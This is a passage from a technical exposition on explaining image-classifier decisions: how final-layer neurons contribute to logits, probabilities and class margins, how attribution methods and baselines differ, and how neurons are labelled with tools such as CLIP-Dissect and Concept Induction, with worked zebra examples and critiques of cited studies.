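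Weight decay makes the average class the standard of comparison. This doesn't solve the problem of the hooves, because a neuron can raise the score for zebra relative to the average class while lowering it relative to horse.

### How a small change in a neuron changes the probability

Another approach is to ask how much the probability would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. The logarithm of the probability is

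log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A small change in h_i changes each logit z_k at the rate w_ki. Differentiating the last term multiplies each of these rates by exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The result is

∂ log p_c / ∂h_i = w_ci − Σ_k p_k w_ki

This is the neuron's weight to class c minus its probability-weighted average weight across classes, the same difference that determines how training changes the activation. In the example, the gradient is 0.087 for stripes, −0.008 for hooves and −0.013 for grass. Adding the same v_i to all of the neuron's class weights also leaves this gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one.

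The average includes class c itself. Taking that term out makes the formula easier to interpret. Let r_k = p_k / (1 − p_c), the share of the remaining probability that goes to rival k. Then

∂ log p_c / ∂h_i = (1 − p_c) (w_ci − Σ_{k≠c} r_k w_ki)

The second factor compares class c with an average of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. For zebra, horse has 99.6% of the remaining probability, so this is nearly a comparison with horse alone. Wang and Wang call an explanation built from this factor the weighted contrast. With it, nobody has to choose the comparison classes by hand, and several classes contribute when several are likely.

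| Stated for zebra | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Does a common shift change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contribution | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Contrast with horse | 4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | No |
| Contrast with car | 4 | 4.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Contrast with the mean of all classes | 2.67 | 1.3 | −0.03 | No |
| Weighted contrast, times activation | 4 | −0.58 | −0.30 | No |
| Gradient of log p, times activation | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.01 | No |

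The last two rows differ only by the factor 1 − p_c, which is 0.043 here. This factor causes saturation, meaning that the gradients of all neurons approach zero as p_c approaches 1. Suppose every activation in the example doubles. Stripes now add 8 instead of 4 to the margin over horse, but the gradient for stripes falls by a factor of about 21, from 0.087 to 0.004, because the probability of zebra rises to 0.998.

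All neurons share this factor, so saturation does not change their order within one image. It does distort comparisons and averages of gradients across images, because the images that the network classified most confidently count least. The gradient of p_c equals p_c times the gradient of log p_c, so it also vanishes as p_c approaches zero.

One way to avoid saturation is to use the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), whose gradient is the weighted contrast without the factor 1 − p_c. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues for using them in language models, which use the same softmax to choose the next piece of text. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also shrinks in these models as they become confident, while the log-odds preserve the gradient signal.

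Another way is to explain the logits instead of the probabilities, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend. In their example, a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, converts the sum of two features into an output between 0 and 1. When the features are 50 and 0, the output is almost 1, and DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 to the active feature, the full rise from the reference output of 0.5. When both features are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each feature gets 0.25. The first feature's score has halved although its value has doubled, whereas its contribution to the logit would have risen from 50 to 100.

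### Logits or probabilities?

Researchers disagree about whether to explain scores or probabilities. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because training compares them with the correct answers and because adding the same amount to every class score does not change them. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from saturation because they take the gradient at a single point. They also tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM, and the maps barely changed. This is expected, because for one image the gradients of the probability and its logarithm differ only by the factor p_c, which is the same everywhere on the map.

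Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with their own code. On nine pretrained networks, they changed pixels very slightly in the direction that each explanation favoured. Changes based on explanations of the logit, with or without the mean over classes subtracted, raised the logit. Changes based on contrasts with the strongest rival or with the weighted rivals raised the probability and the accuracy. These results are partly built into the test, since following the gradient of a quantity tends to raise that quantity, but they confirm that a higher logit is not the same as a better decision.

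Their other experiment used a VGG-16 fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species, and included only pictures for which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They made Grad-CAM maps for the two most probable species and blurred everything outside the regions that supported one of them. Before blurring, the second species had on average 28.8% of the probability shared by the two. Keeping only the regions that supported it raised this to 46.1% when the maps came from its logit, and to 75.9% with the weighted contrast. For the top species, the share rose from 71.2% to 74.7% with the logit maps and 85.8% with the weighted contrast. The measure favors the contrastive maps because it depends only on the margin between the two species, but that margin also decides close cases.

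Maps that subtracted the mean over classes looked almost the same as the plain logit maps. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to the small weight each of the other classes has in the mean. A mean weight vector close to zero would have the same effect, because subtracting it would change little.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports opposing evidence. It uses networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that makes the network choose a particular class. Because the trigger's position is known, the benchmark can check whether an explanation finds it. Gradient-based methods and methods that add up gradients along a path located triggers better from logits than from probabilities, although the difference narrowed as the number of classes grew.

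These findings are compatible, because finding a pattern that raises a class score is a different task from finding what separates two similar birds. For neurons in the layer before the output, there is also little need to choose between logits and probabilities. The margin between two classes is the difference between their logits, so it is linear in the activations and does not saturate. It is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it.

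### Reading digits from a weight matrix

The decision weights can be informative on their own. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) trained a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons and ten outputs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They displayed the weights from the 16 neurons to the digits as a heatmap and read a positive weight as evidence for a digit and a negative weight as evidence against it.

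They report that digit 0 has positive weights from neurons 6 and 8 and negative weights from neurons 4 and 5. Digit 3 has a strongly positive weight from neuron 3 and a negative weight from neuron 8. Neuron 1 has a positive weight to digit 9, and its weight to digit 6 is among the most negative in the matrix.

Some of this still holds despite the shift argument. Neuron 8 has a positive weight to 0 and a negative weight to 3, and adding the same number to both doesn't change the difference between them. So whenever neuron 8 is active, it raises the probability of 0 relative to 3. In the same way, neuron 1 raises the probability of 9 relative to 6.

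We learn much less from the sign of a single weight. Neuron 5 has negative weights to 0, 1 and 6. If its weight to 0 were −1 and its weights to the other nine digits were all −2, it would be evidence for 0, despite the negative sign. Yerrapati and colleagues trained the network with Adam for ten epochs and mention no weight decay, so a neuron's weights to the ten digits need not average zero. Neuron 6 has positive weights to both 0 and 1, so we would need their sizes to tell which of the two it supports more.

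The same caution applies to *An interpretation of the final fully connected layer* (Siddhartha, 2022), which repeatedly splits each class's decision weights, first into positive and negative, to find the class's most distinctive and most confusing features. In a picture of a hog, the neurons with positive weights responded to the animal and those with negative weights to parts of a fence. In a network whose average weights are near zero, the negative weights mean roughly that the fence supports "hog" less than it supports the average class. The paper's evidence is a few example pictures.

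A positive weight also shows only how a neuron affects a class score when it is active, not how often it is active. Yerrapati and colleagues suggest that the features of neurons 6 and 8 occur more often in images of 0, but neurons with positive weights for 0 might rarely be active for that digit. We can't rank neurons by the size of their weights either, because a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights can be made larger and its activations proportionally smaller without changing the class scores.

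They also conclude from the heatmap that the network does not rely on any single neuron, because each digit has sizeable weights from several. That may be true of the digits in general, but one neuron could still supply most of the margin for a particular image. Checking this requires running the image through the network and calculating (w_ci − w_ki) h_i for each of the 16 neurons.

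## Measuring one neuron's share in a decision

Weight times activation is one way to measure what a neuron adds to a class score. Other methods remove the neuron, follow gradients or average over many combinations of neurons. If the target is a logit and the neurons feed it directly, all these methods give the same result. If the target is a probability, or if more layers follow, their results can differ, even on whether the neuron raised or lowered the target.

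### Four methods that agree on a logit

Measuring a neuron's effect requires a baseline, an activation h_i⁰ that stands for the neuron's absence. Zero is the usual choice.

Ablation sets the neuron to its baseline and records how far the logit falls. The bias and the terms of all other neurons stay the same and cancel, which leaves

w_ci h_i − w_ci h_i⁰ = w_ci (h_i − h_i⁰)

Gradient times activation difference multiplies the slope ∂z_c/∂h_i by h_i − h_i⁰. The slope is w_ci, so the result is the same.

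Integrated gradients moves all the neurons together from their baselines to their actual activations and averages the slope along the way:

(h_i − h_i⁰) ∫₀¹ (∂z_c/∂h_i) dα = w_ci (h_i − h_i⁰)

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. The slope equals w_ci at every point, so its average is also w_ci.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To calculate it for neuron i, we start with every neuron at its baseline, switch the neurons to their actual activations one at a time, and record how much the logit changes when we switch neuron i. We then average this change over all possible orders. In a linear layer, the change is w_ci (h_i − h_i⁰) no matter which neurons we switched earlier, so every order gives the same value.

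The shares also add up exactly:

Σ_i w_ci (h_i − h_i⁰) = z_c(h) − z_c(h⁰)

The same holds for the margin between classes c and k, with w_ci − w_ki in place of w_ci. Rescaling a ReLU neuron does not change its share either, if the baseline is scaled by the same factor.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) worked out much of this agreement for the layer before the output in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Their units are directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, but the formulas also cover single neurons if each direction contains just one. They showed that, with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, ablation and RISE all rank the units by their contributions to the logit. RISE keeps unit i at full strength, multiplies the other units by random numbers between 0 and 1, and averages the resulting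 logits.

They also proved that these four methods get the best possible scores on three common tests. The deletion test sets units to zero, starting with the highest ranked, and checks how fast the logit falls. The insertion test adds units back to an empty layer. μFidelity removes random groups of units and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of each group's scores. The deletion result holds because the fastest way to lower a sum is to remove its largest terms first.

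This is a weaker endorsement than "best possible" suggests. The tests measure the logit and set units to zero, just as the methods do. Scores can also rank units correctly without being shares. In the zebra example, RISE gives 5.6 to stripes, 5.1 to hooves and 3.7 to grass. The order is right, but grass added only 0.2 to the logit, and the three scores add up to 14.4, twice the logit. In the appendix by Fel and colleagues, integrated gradients gives only half of each contribution. That must be a slip, since the shares would then add up to half the change in the logit, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

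Some popular methods give different results. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the activations, both return only the weight, regardless of how active the neuron was. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, which is zero for every neuron because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy.

### Zero or average?

A zero baseline treats an inactive neuron as absent. An average baseline compares the neuron's activation with its mean over a set of images, so the share reflects what is unusual about this image.

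The two can rank neurons differently. Suppose the zebra network has a fourth neuron, for wheels, with a weight of −1 to zebra. Its activation in this picture is zero, so all the earlier numbers stay the same.

| Neuron | Weight to zebra | Activation | Average activation | Share with zero baseline | Share with average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Hooves | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
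| Grass | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Wheels rank last with a zero baseline but second, ahead of hooves, with an average baseline, because the absence of wheels is evidence that the picture shows a zebra. A zero baseline always gives an inactive neuron a share of zero, so it can never count an absence as evidence.

The zero-baseline shares add up to 7.2, the whole logit, because the biases are zero. The average-baseline shares add up to 4.7, the difference between 7.2 and the logit of 2.5 that the average activations would produce. The average depends on which images are included. In a collection of only horses and zebras, the hooves neuron's activation might average 3, and its share in this picture would be zero.

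A baseline can also be an image, such as a plain black one. The neuron's baseline is then its activation for that image, which may not be zero because the biases in earlier layers can activate neurons even when every pixel is zero.

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) average the output over values that the removed input could plausibly have had, given the rest, instead of using a fixed baseline. They mainly apply this to patches of pixels but also give a version for hidden neurons. For a logit, this is equivalent to using the neuron's expected activation, given the other neurons, as the baseline.

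This works well for pixels, since a patch of sky that is predictable from its surroundings gets a small share, but it can fail for neurons. If two neurons respond to stripes and always have the same activation, each is perfectly predictable from the other, so both get a share of zero, even if together they determined the classification.

### When the target is a probability

The four methods agree because the slope of a logit never changes. The slope of a probability does. Removing stripes from the zebra picture lowers the probability of zebra from 0.957 to 0.288, and horse wins with 0.709. Removing hooves, as before, raises it to 0.962. The methods now give different shares, here with a zero baseline:

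| Method, applied to the probability of zebra | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.166 | −0.024 | −0.012 | 0.129 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.608 | 0.048 | −0.032 | 0.623 |
| Shapley value | 0.643 | 0.001 | −0.021 | 0.623 |
| Ablation | 0.668 | −0.005 | −0.011 | 0.653 |

With every neuron at zero, the three classes are equally likely, so the probability of zebra rises by 0.623 in total. Only integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide exactly this amount among the neurons. Gradient times activation gives a total that is far too low because the probability has almost saturated.

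Hooves have a positive score under two methods and a negative score under the other two. All four scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Ablation starts from the actual activations, where horse is the only serious alternative and hooves favour horse. Integrated gradients starts with all activations at zero, where car still has a third of the probability and hooves are strong evidence against car. It then adds up the effects along the path to the actual activations, so its score includes both situations.

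Using log-odds avoids some of this trouble. Zintgraf and colleagues measure a feature by its weight of evidence, the amount by which removing it lowers the base-2 log-odds of the class. Stripes have a weight of evidence of 5.8 bits, or exactly 4 in natural logarithms, because no other class has a weight for stripes. Hooves have −0.19 bits, so they still count slightly against zebra.

In a real network, as with the elephant pictures, the map made after the softmax depends on the rival classes. GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a cockatoo. In their maps of the photograph, the bird's face supported the decision, but parts of its body weighed against it. The researchers suggest that the body counted as evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

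### When more layers follow

The agreement also ends one layer further back. Suppose a neuron in fc7 adds up two fc6 neurons with activations 3 and 2, subtracts 3, and applies a ReLU. Its activation is max(0, 3 + 2 − 3) = 2. If its weight to some class is 1 and nothing else affects the logit, the four methods divide the logit of 2 as follows, with zero baselines:

| Method | fc6 neuron with activation 3 | fc6 neuron with activation 2 | Sum |
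|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablation | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Neither neuron can activate the fc7 neuron alone, so ablation attributes the full effect to each. The Shapley value splits the effect equally because both neurons are needed. Integrated gradients splits it 3 to 2 because the ReLU is active only for the last 40% of the path, where the two neurons' values grow in proportion to their activations. Gradient times activation does not account for the threshold of 3.

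Analyzing a whole network requires choosing one of these methods. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, who developed CODEC, chose integrated gradients for ResNet-50. They changed the image in ten steps from a baseline picture to the actual one, tracking how each hidden neuron changed and how strongly the target, the highest logit, responded to that neuron. They then added up the results over all positions in a channel to get one signed number per channel. Repeating this for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images gave a table of channels by images for each layer studied.

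Most of this work is unnecessary in the layer before the output. Moving the image in a straight line moves the neurons' activations along a curve, but the slope is w_ci everywhere on that curve, so the result is again w_ci (h_i − h_i⁰). Melander and colleagues describe a simpler method that also assumes each neuron responds linearly to the pixels, and it can give a different value even in this layer.

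In every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations. Many channels were active for an image but had little effect on its highest logit. A strongly active channel may also lower the score, which is visible from the sign of its contribution but not from its activation, because a ReLU's output is never negative.

Melander and colleagues also found that CODEC's groups of contributing channels matched ImageNet classes more closely than groups found from activations, particularly in the middle layers. However, this comparison favours contributions because they are calculated starting from the logit of the predicted class, whereas middle-layer activations are calculated without using the network's answer. Removing channels provides better evidence. Disabling a class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen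 by activation.

Using the highest logit as the target also has a drawback, because adding the same amount to a neuron's weights for every class can change the sign of its contribution to one logit. As a check, Melander and colleagues computed contributions to the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. These were about as sparse as the contributions to the highest logit, but that does not show that the same channels mattered.

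### What relevance propagation sends back

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes the choice of target especially clear because it starts by assigning an amount of "relevance" to the output units. It then passes this relevance back layer by layer to the pixels. A common rule divides each unit's relevance among the neurons feeding it in proportion to their positive contributions, and gives none for negative contributions.

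Standard LRP starts with the target's logit on the target class and zero on every other class. For zebra, it sends back 7.2 and does not use the horse logit. All three contributions to the zebra logit are positive, so each neuron receives exactly what it contributed: 4 for stripes, 3 for hooves and 0.2 for grass.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP maps of the same image were almost identical for different classes. In pictures with a zebra and an elephant, the maps highlighted both animals whichever one was the target. They attribute this to the ReLUs and max-pooling, which determine the paths that relevance can take. Inactive neurons receive no relevance for any class, so most of the pattern doesn't depend on the class.

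The contrastive version, CLRP, subtracts a second relevance map from the first and keeps only the positive values. In one variant, the second map comes from spreading the target's logit evenly over all the other classes. In the other, it comes from reversing the signs of the target's decision weights, so that relevance flows to the neurons that oppose the target. This second variant does not use the other classes' weights, so shifting every class's weights by the same amount can still change its result.

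Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to weighting the other classes equally. Their method, SGLRP, starts from the gradient of the target's probability p_t with respect to each logit. The gradient is p_t (1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t p_k for each other class k, so more probable classes get larger negative values.

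| What the method places on each class | Zebra | Horse | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| CLRP, even spread | 7.2 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| SGLRP | 0.0414 | −0.0412 | −0.0002 |

With 1,000 classes, CLRP would put only −0.007 on horse, the same as on every irrelevant class, while SGLRP would still distinguish horse from them. Subtracting the mean over all classes has the same weakness as CLRP. The CLRP and SGLRP values in each row sum to zero, so the relevance they pass back cannot be read as portions of a logit or a probability.

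CLRP did better than LRP in the tests, but not always by a wide margin. Gu and colleagues covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch at the strongest point of each map and measured the average drop in the correct class's output. On AlexNet the drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for CLRP with the even spread. On VGG16 it was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 for CLRP. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that they criticise for ignoring the class, did best on VGG16, with a drop of 0.448. Many ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object without separating classes.

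Iwana and colleagues therefore repeated the test on VGG16 with the second most probable class as the target. Covering the patch chosen by SGLRP lowered that class's probability the most at every patch size. Covering the patch chosen by LRP raised it, probably because the patch lay on the object of the most probable class. For the correct class, SGLRP did better than LRP and CLRP, but Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better than SGLRP with patches of 5 by 5 pixels or more.

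The target can also be a hidden neuron. Gu and colleagues compared eight active fc6 neurons in VGG16 using a picture of a toy shop. LRP produced nearly the same map for all eight, while the variant of CLRP with reversed weights linked them to different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the patch that CLRP identified for a neuron usually lowered that neuron's activation most, but this test used only one picture.

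### The choices behind one number

The hooves neuron in the zebra picture has an activation of 3 and fixed weights, yet its share can be any of the following:

| Target | Zero baseline | Average baseline of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of zebra | 3 | 1 |
| Margin of zebra over horse | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Margin of zebra over car | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of zebra, by ablation | −0.005 | −0.007 |

In the last row, lowering hooves to their average raises the probability of zebra more than removing them completely does, because car regains some probability when there are no hooves.

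For the logit and the two margins, the neurons' shares add up exactly to the target's change from the baseline, and all four methods give each neuron the same share. Whoever explains the decision has to choose the target, the baseline and the rival class, and a statement such as "hooves contributed 3" is incomplete without them.

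## Finding out what a neuron responds to

A statement such as "hooves contributed 3" also depends on "hooves" being the right label for the neuron. The zebra example assumed that its neurons responded to stripes, hooves and grass. In a trained network, someone has to find a label for each neuron and then check it on new images.

### The images that activate a neuron most

The simplest method needs only a collection of images. A researcher runs each image through the network, records the neuron's activation and looks at the few images with the highest activations. If they all show beds, "bed" is a plausible label. MILAN, a baseline in *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), automates the labelling by using a model trained on people's descriptions of such image sets to write a phrase for each neuron.

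The images that activate a neuron most strongly usually share several things. Photographs of beds also tend to show pillows, lamps and bedroom walls, and the neuron may respond to any of these. These images also come from only the top of the neuron's activation range, yet many of its contributions to class scores come from moderate activations that nobody looked at when choosing its label. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, account for moderate activations by dividing a neuron's activations into ranges and searching for a separate label for each.

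### Synthesised images

Activation maximisation doesn't search for an image but creates one. It starts from random noise and computes how each pixel would change the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the image x that maximises

h_i(x) − R(x)

where R is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without some such restriction the result tends to look like noise. The resulting picture is called a feature visualization. It has the advantage of isolating what raises the activation from whatever happens to accompany it in photographs.

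Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, object that such a picture may have little to do with how the neuron treats photographs. They first proved that the two can come apart completely, by building a "fooling circuit" into Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images, and three more units, which can be written with a large constant k:

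B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues applied this construction to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss came from the classifier E, which was wrong about 0.5% of the time.

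A second way to manipulate feature visualizations needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so this method adds units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range seen in photographs. With these units added, all 512 channels in one layer of ResNet-50 had nearly identical feature visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

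Both tricks require access to the network, and nobody is likely to have tampered with an ordinary classifier, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested unmodified networks. If a synthesised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that the networks process the two kinds of image largely along different paths, and concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

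That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. A synthesised image shows something that activates the neuron, though not necessarily what activates it in photographs. The image can still suggest a label, but the label then has to be tested on photographs. People also often find these images hard to interpret.

### Choosing a word with CLIP

CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, chooses a label from a list of words and needs no annotated images. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into two lists of numbers. CLIP's training makes these lists similar when the text describes the image. The method has three steps:

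1. CLIP scores how well each word on the list fits each image in a collection. With N images and M words, this gives a table of N by M scores.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records the neuron's activation for each. For a convolutional channel, this is the average over its grid.
3. The method compares the neuron's activations with the column of scores for each word and picks the word that matches best.

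The choice of comparison in the last step matters a lot. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A better score for a word t is

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The first term is high when the word fits those images. The second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image, such as "photo", and λ sets how strongly. The version that worked best, SoftWPMI, replaces the sharp boundary of B with a probability that each image belongs to it.

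Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on output neurons, whose correct label is the class name. For ResNet-50, they used a language model that compares phrases to measure how similar each label was to the class name, with identical phrases scoring 1.

| Method | List of possible labels | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | concepts from its own annotated images | 0.30 |
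| MILAN | none, writes free text | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | the 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The last two rows use the same network, images and method, so the whole difference comes from the word list. If the right word is missing, CLIP-Dissect still returns the closest one on the list. For hidden neurons, nobody knows in advance which words the list needs. When people judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons, they found a good match for 65.5% on average.

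### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

A single word is too simple a label for some neurons. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses logical formulas instead, such as "bed OR sofa" or "road AND NOT car". According to *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating textual neuron labels, the method first compares a channel with single concepts, as Network Dissection does. It keeps the few concepts with the highest intersection over union, extends each with another concept, and keeps the best formulas. It then repeats the extension and selection until the formulas reach a set length.

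This search can miss the best formula because it drops any concept that looks unpromising early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that always finds the formula with the greatest overlap. But greater overlap does not always mean a better explanation, because a longer formula can always match at least as well as a shorter one by repeating the shorter one's terms. "Bed OR sofa OR airplane" may have the greatest overlap only because it covers more of the neuron's accidental responses, or the neuron may detect all three. Mu and Andreas found many neurons with abstract but coherent labels, and others that were polysemantic, meaning that they detected several unrelated things.

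Like Network Dissection, the method needs a grid of positions, which the neurons of fc7 or an added dense layer lack.

### Concept Induction

Concept Induction works for neurons whose output is not a spatial grid. It uses logical reasoning to find a description that fits one set of examples but not another. Dalal and colleagues applied it to the 64 dense-layer neurons of their ResNet50V2 scene classifier.

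For each neuron, they found its highest activation over 1,370 images. The positive set P contained every image with at least 80% of that value, and the negative set N every image with at most 20% of it. They took the names of the objects in each image from ADE20K's annotations and looked them up in their hierarchy of Wikipedia categories. A program called ECII then searched for the category, or combination of categories, that best separated the two sets. It measured success by coverage:

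coverage = (positives that fit the label + negatives that do not fit it) / (all positives and negatives)

For neuron 1, the best label was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

High coverage is weak evidence on its own that a label fits a neuron, because few images reach 80% of the neuron's peak activation (the positives) and many stay below 20% (the negatives). With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, a label that fits none of the images gets all the negatives right and has a coverage of 0.990. In the results, neuron 60 received the label "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images found for that label activated it.

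Dalal and colleagues treated each label as a hypothesis about what activates a neuron. They searched Google Images for the label, collected up to 200 pictures and ran 80% of them through the network. If at least 80% of these target images activated the neuron, they considered the label confirmed. They used the 20% of pictures they had held back for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all images by activation and checks whether target images tend to rank higher than images found for other labels.

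They also tested labels from CLIP-Dissect, with its list of 20,000 words, and from the language model GPT-4 in the same way. They gave GPT-4 the names of the objects in the positive images and in one negative image per class, and asked what the first group had that the second lacked.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among them | Significant in the second test | Label for neuron 1 | Target images that activated neuron 1 | Other images that activated it |
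|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 | restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 | Street Scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |

GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for the most neurons, while Concept Induction produced the most distinct confirmed labels. GPT-4's count may be one too low. Dalal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.164 for neuron 31, but its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016, which would be significant.

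Many of GPT-4's labels are scenes, such as "Bathroom", "Kitchen" and "Living Room", and most of these are also classes of the network. These labels are easy to confirm but don't explain much. Saying that the network chose "bathroom" because a bathroom neuron was active adds little to the class name. Concept Induction's label for neuron 8, "Shower_stall, cistern", at least names objects that a person can look for in the picture.

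CLIP-Dissect was at a disadvantage because it did not have the object annotations that Concept Induction and GPT-4 both used. It also had only the ADE20K test images, and Oikarinen and Weng found that it does better with larger collections. It gave the label "restaurants" to seven neurons, and none of these labels passed.

Labels also have to make sense to people. In a separate study, Dalal and colleagues asked people which of two lists of concepts better described the difference between two groups of images. People preferred human-written lists to ECII's in 83% of comparisons and to GPT-4's in 69%. They preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's in 63%. The lists described groups of scenes, not neurons, but ECII's neuron labels include "crapper", "tanklid" and "pipage", so it isn't surprising that people liked ECII's lists least.

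The layer may still encode a concept when a single neuron's label for it fails. Dalal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from Concept Induction using the activations of all 64 neurons. Linear classifiers correctly classified 91.5% of new images on average across 69 concepts, and 91.7% for paper towels, which neuron 60 had missed entirely.

### What counts as "activating" a neuron

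The percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before it counts as activated. In Dalal and colleagues' results for each label, the captions give this threshold as 80% of the neuron's highest activation, but the figures show that it was zero.

The results list 95.5% of target images and 85.0% of other images as activating neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation" (the strip between two carriageways). In a later analysis in the same study, these are exactly the percentages of images with activations above zero. Only 2.9% of the other images exceed 60% of the maximum activation, so 85.0% of them cannot exceed 80%. The results for most of the other neurons also match the above-zero figures.

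A confirmed label means that at least 80% of the target images activated the neuron, however weakly. Because the rule uses only the target images, a neuron that is active for most images would pass with almost any label. Neuron 43 passed with the labels from all three methods, which were "central_reservation", "highways" and "Outdoor Urban Scene".

The second test is stricter because it compares target images with other images. The label "building" failed it for neuron 0, which was active for 81% of building images and 73% of the rest. But a significant result shows only that target images activate the neuron more than other images do. The label "central reservation" passed easily for neuron 43, even though the neuron's average activation was 3.7 for other images, compared with 7.4 for central reservations.

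### How often an active crosswalk neuron means a crosswalk

Neuron 1 has one of the better labels. In the second test, 43 of the 47 crosswalk images (91.5%) activated it, with a mean activation of 4.17. Of the images found for other labels, 28.9% activated it, with a mean of 0.67 when zeros are included. Those that did activate it averaged about 2.3, roughly half the average for crosswalk images that activated it. These false responses are large enough to matter in a class score.

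Some of the errors are understandable. Most of the crosswalk images that failed to activate the neuron were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. The other images that activated it included roads, cars and a fire hydrant, and several contained bushes. ECII's third-choice label for the neuron was "bushes, bush", and 48% of the images found for that label activated it.

Someone reading an explanation knows that the neuron was active and wants to know whether the picture shows a crosswalk. The answer also depends on how common crosswalks are. Suppose they appear in 5% of images. Then

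P(crosswalk | active) = (0.05 × 0.915) / (0.05 × 0.915 + 0.95 × 0.289) ≈ 0.14

Out of 1,000 images, 50 show a crosswalk, and about 46 of these activate the neuron. About 275 of the other 950 also activate it, so only about 14% of the activating images (46 of 321) show a crosswalk. Crosswalks would have to appear in about 24% of all images for half of the activating images to show one.

The figure of 28.9% also depends on what the other images show, and many of them showed indoor objects such as soap dishes and teapots. A collection of street photographs would contain more crosswalks, but it would probably also produce more false responses. The tests don't show whether neuron 1 responds to crosswalks or to streets, since GPT-4's label "Street Scene" did about as well. Finding out would require comparing the neuron's responses to streets with and without crosswalks.

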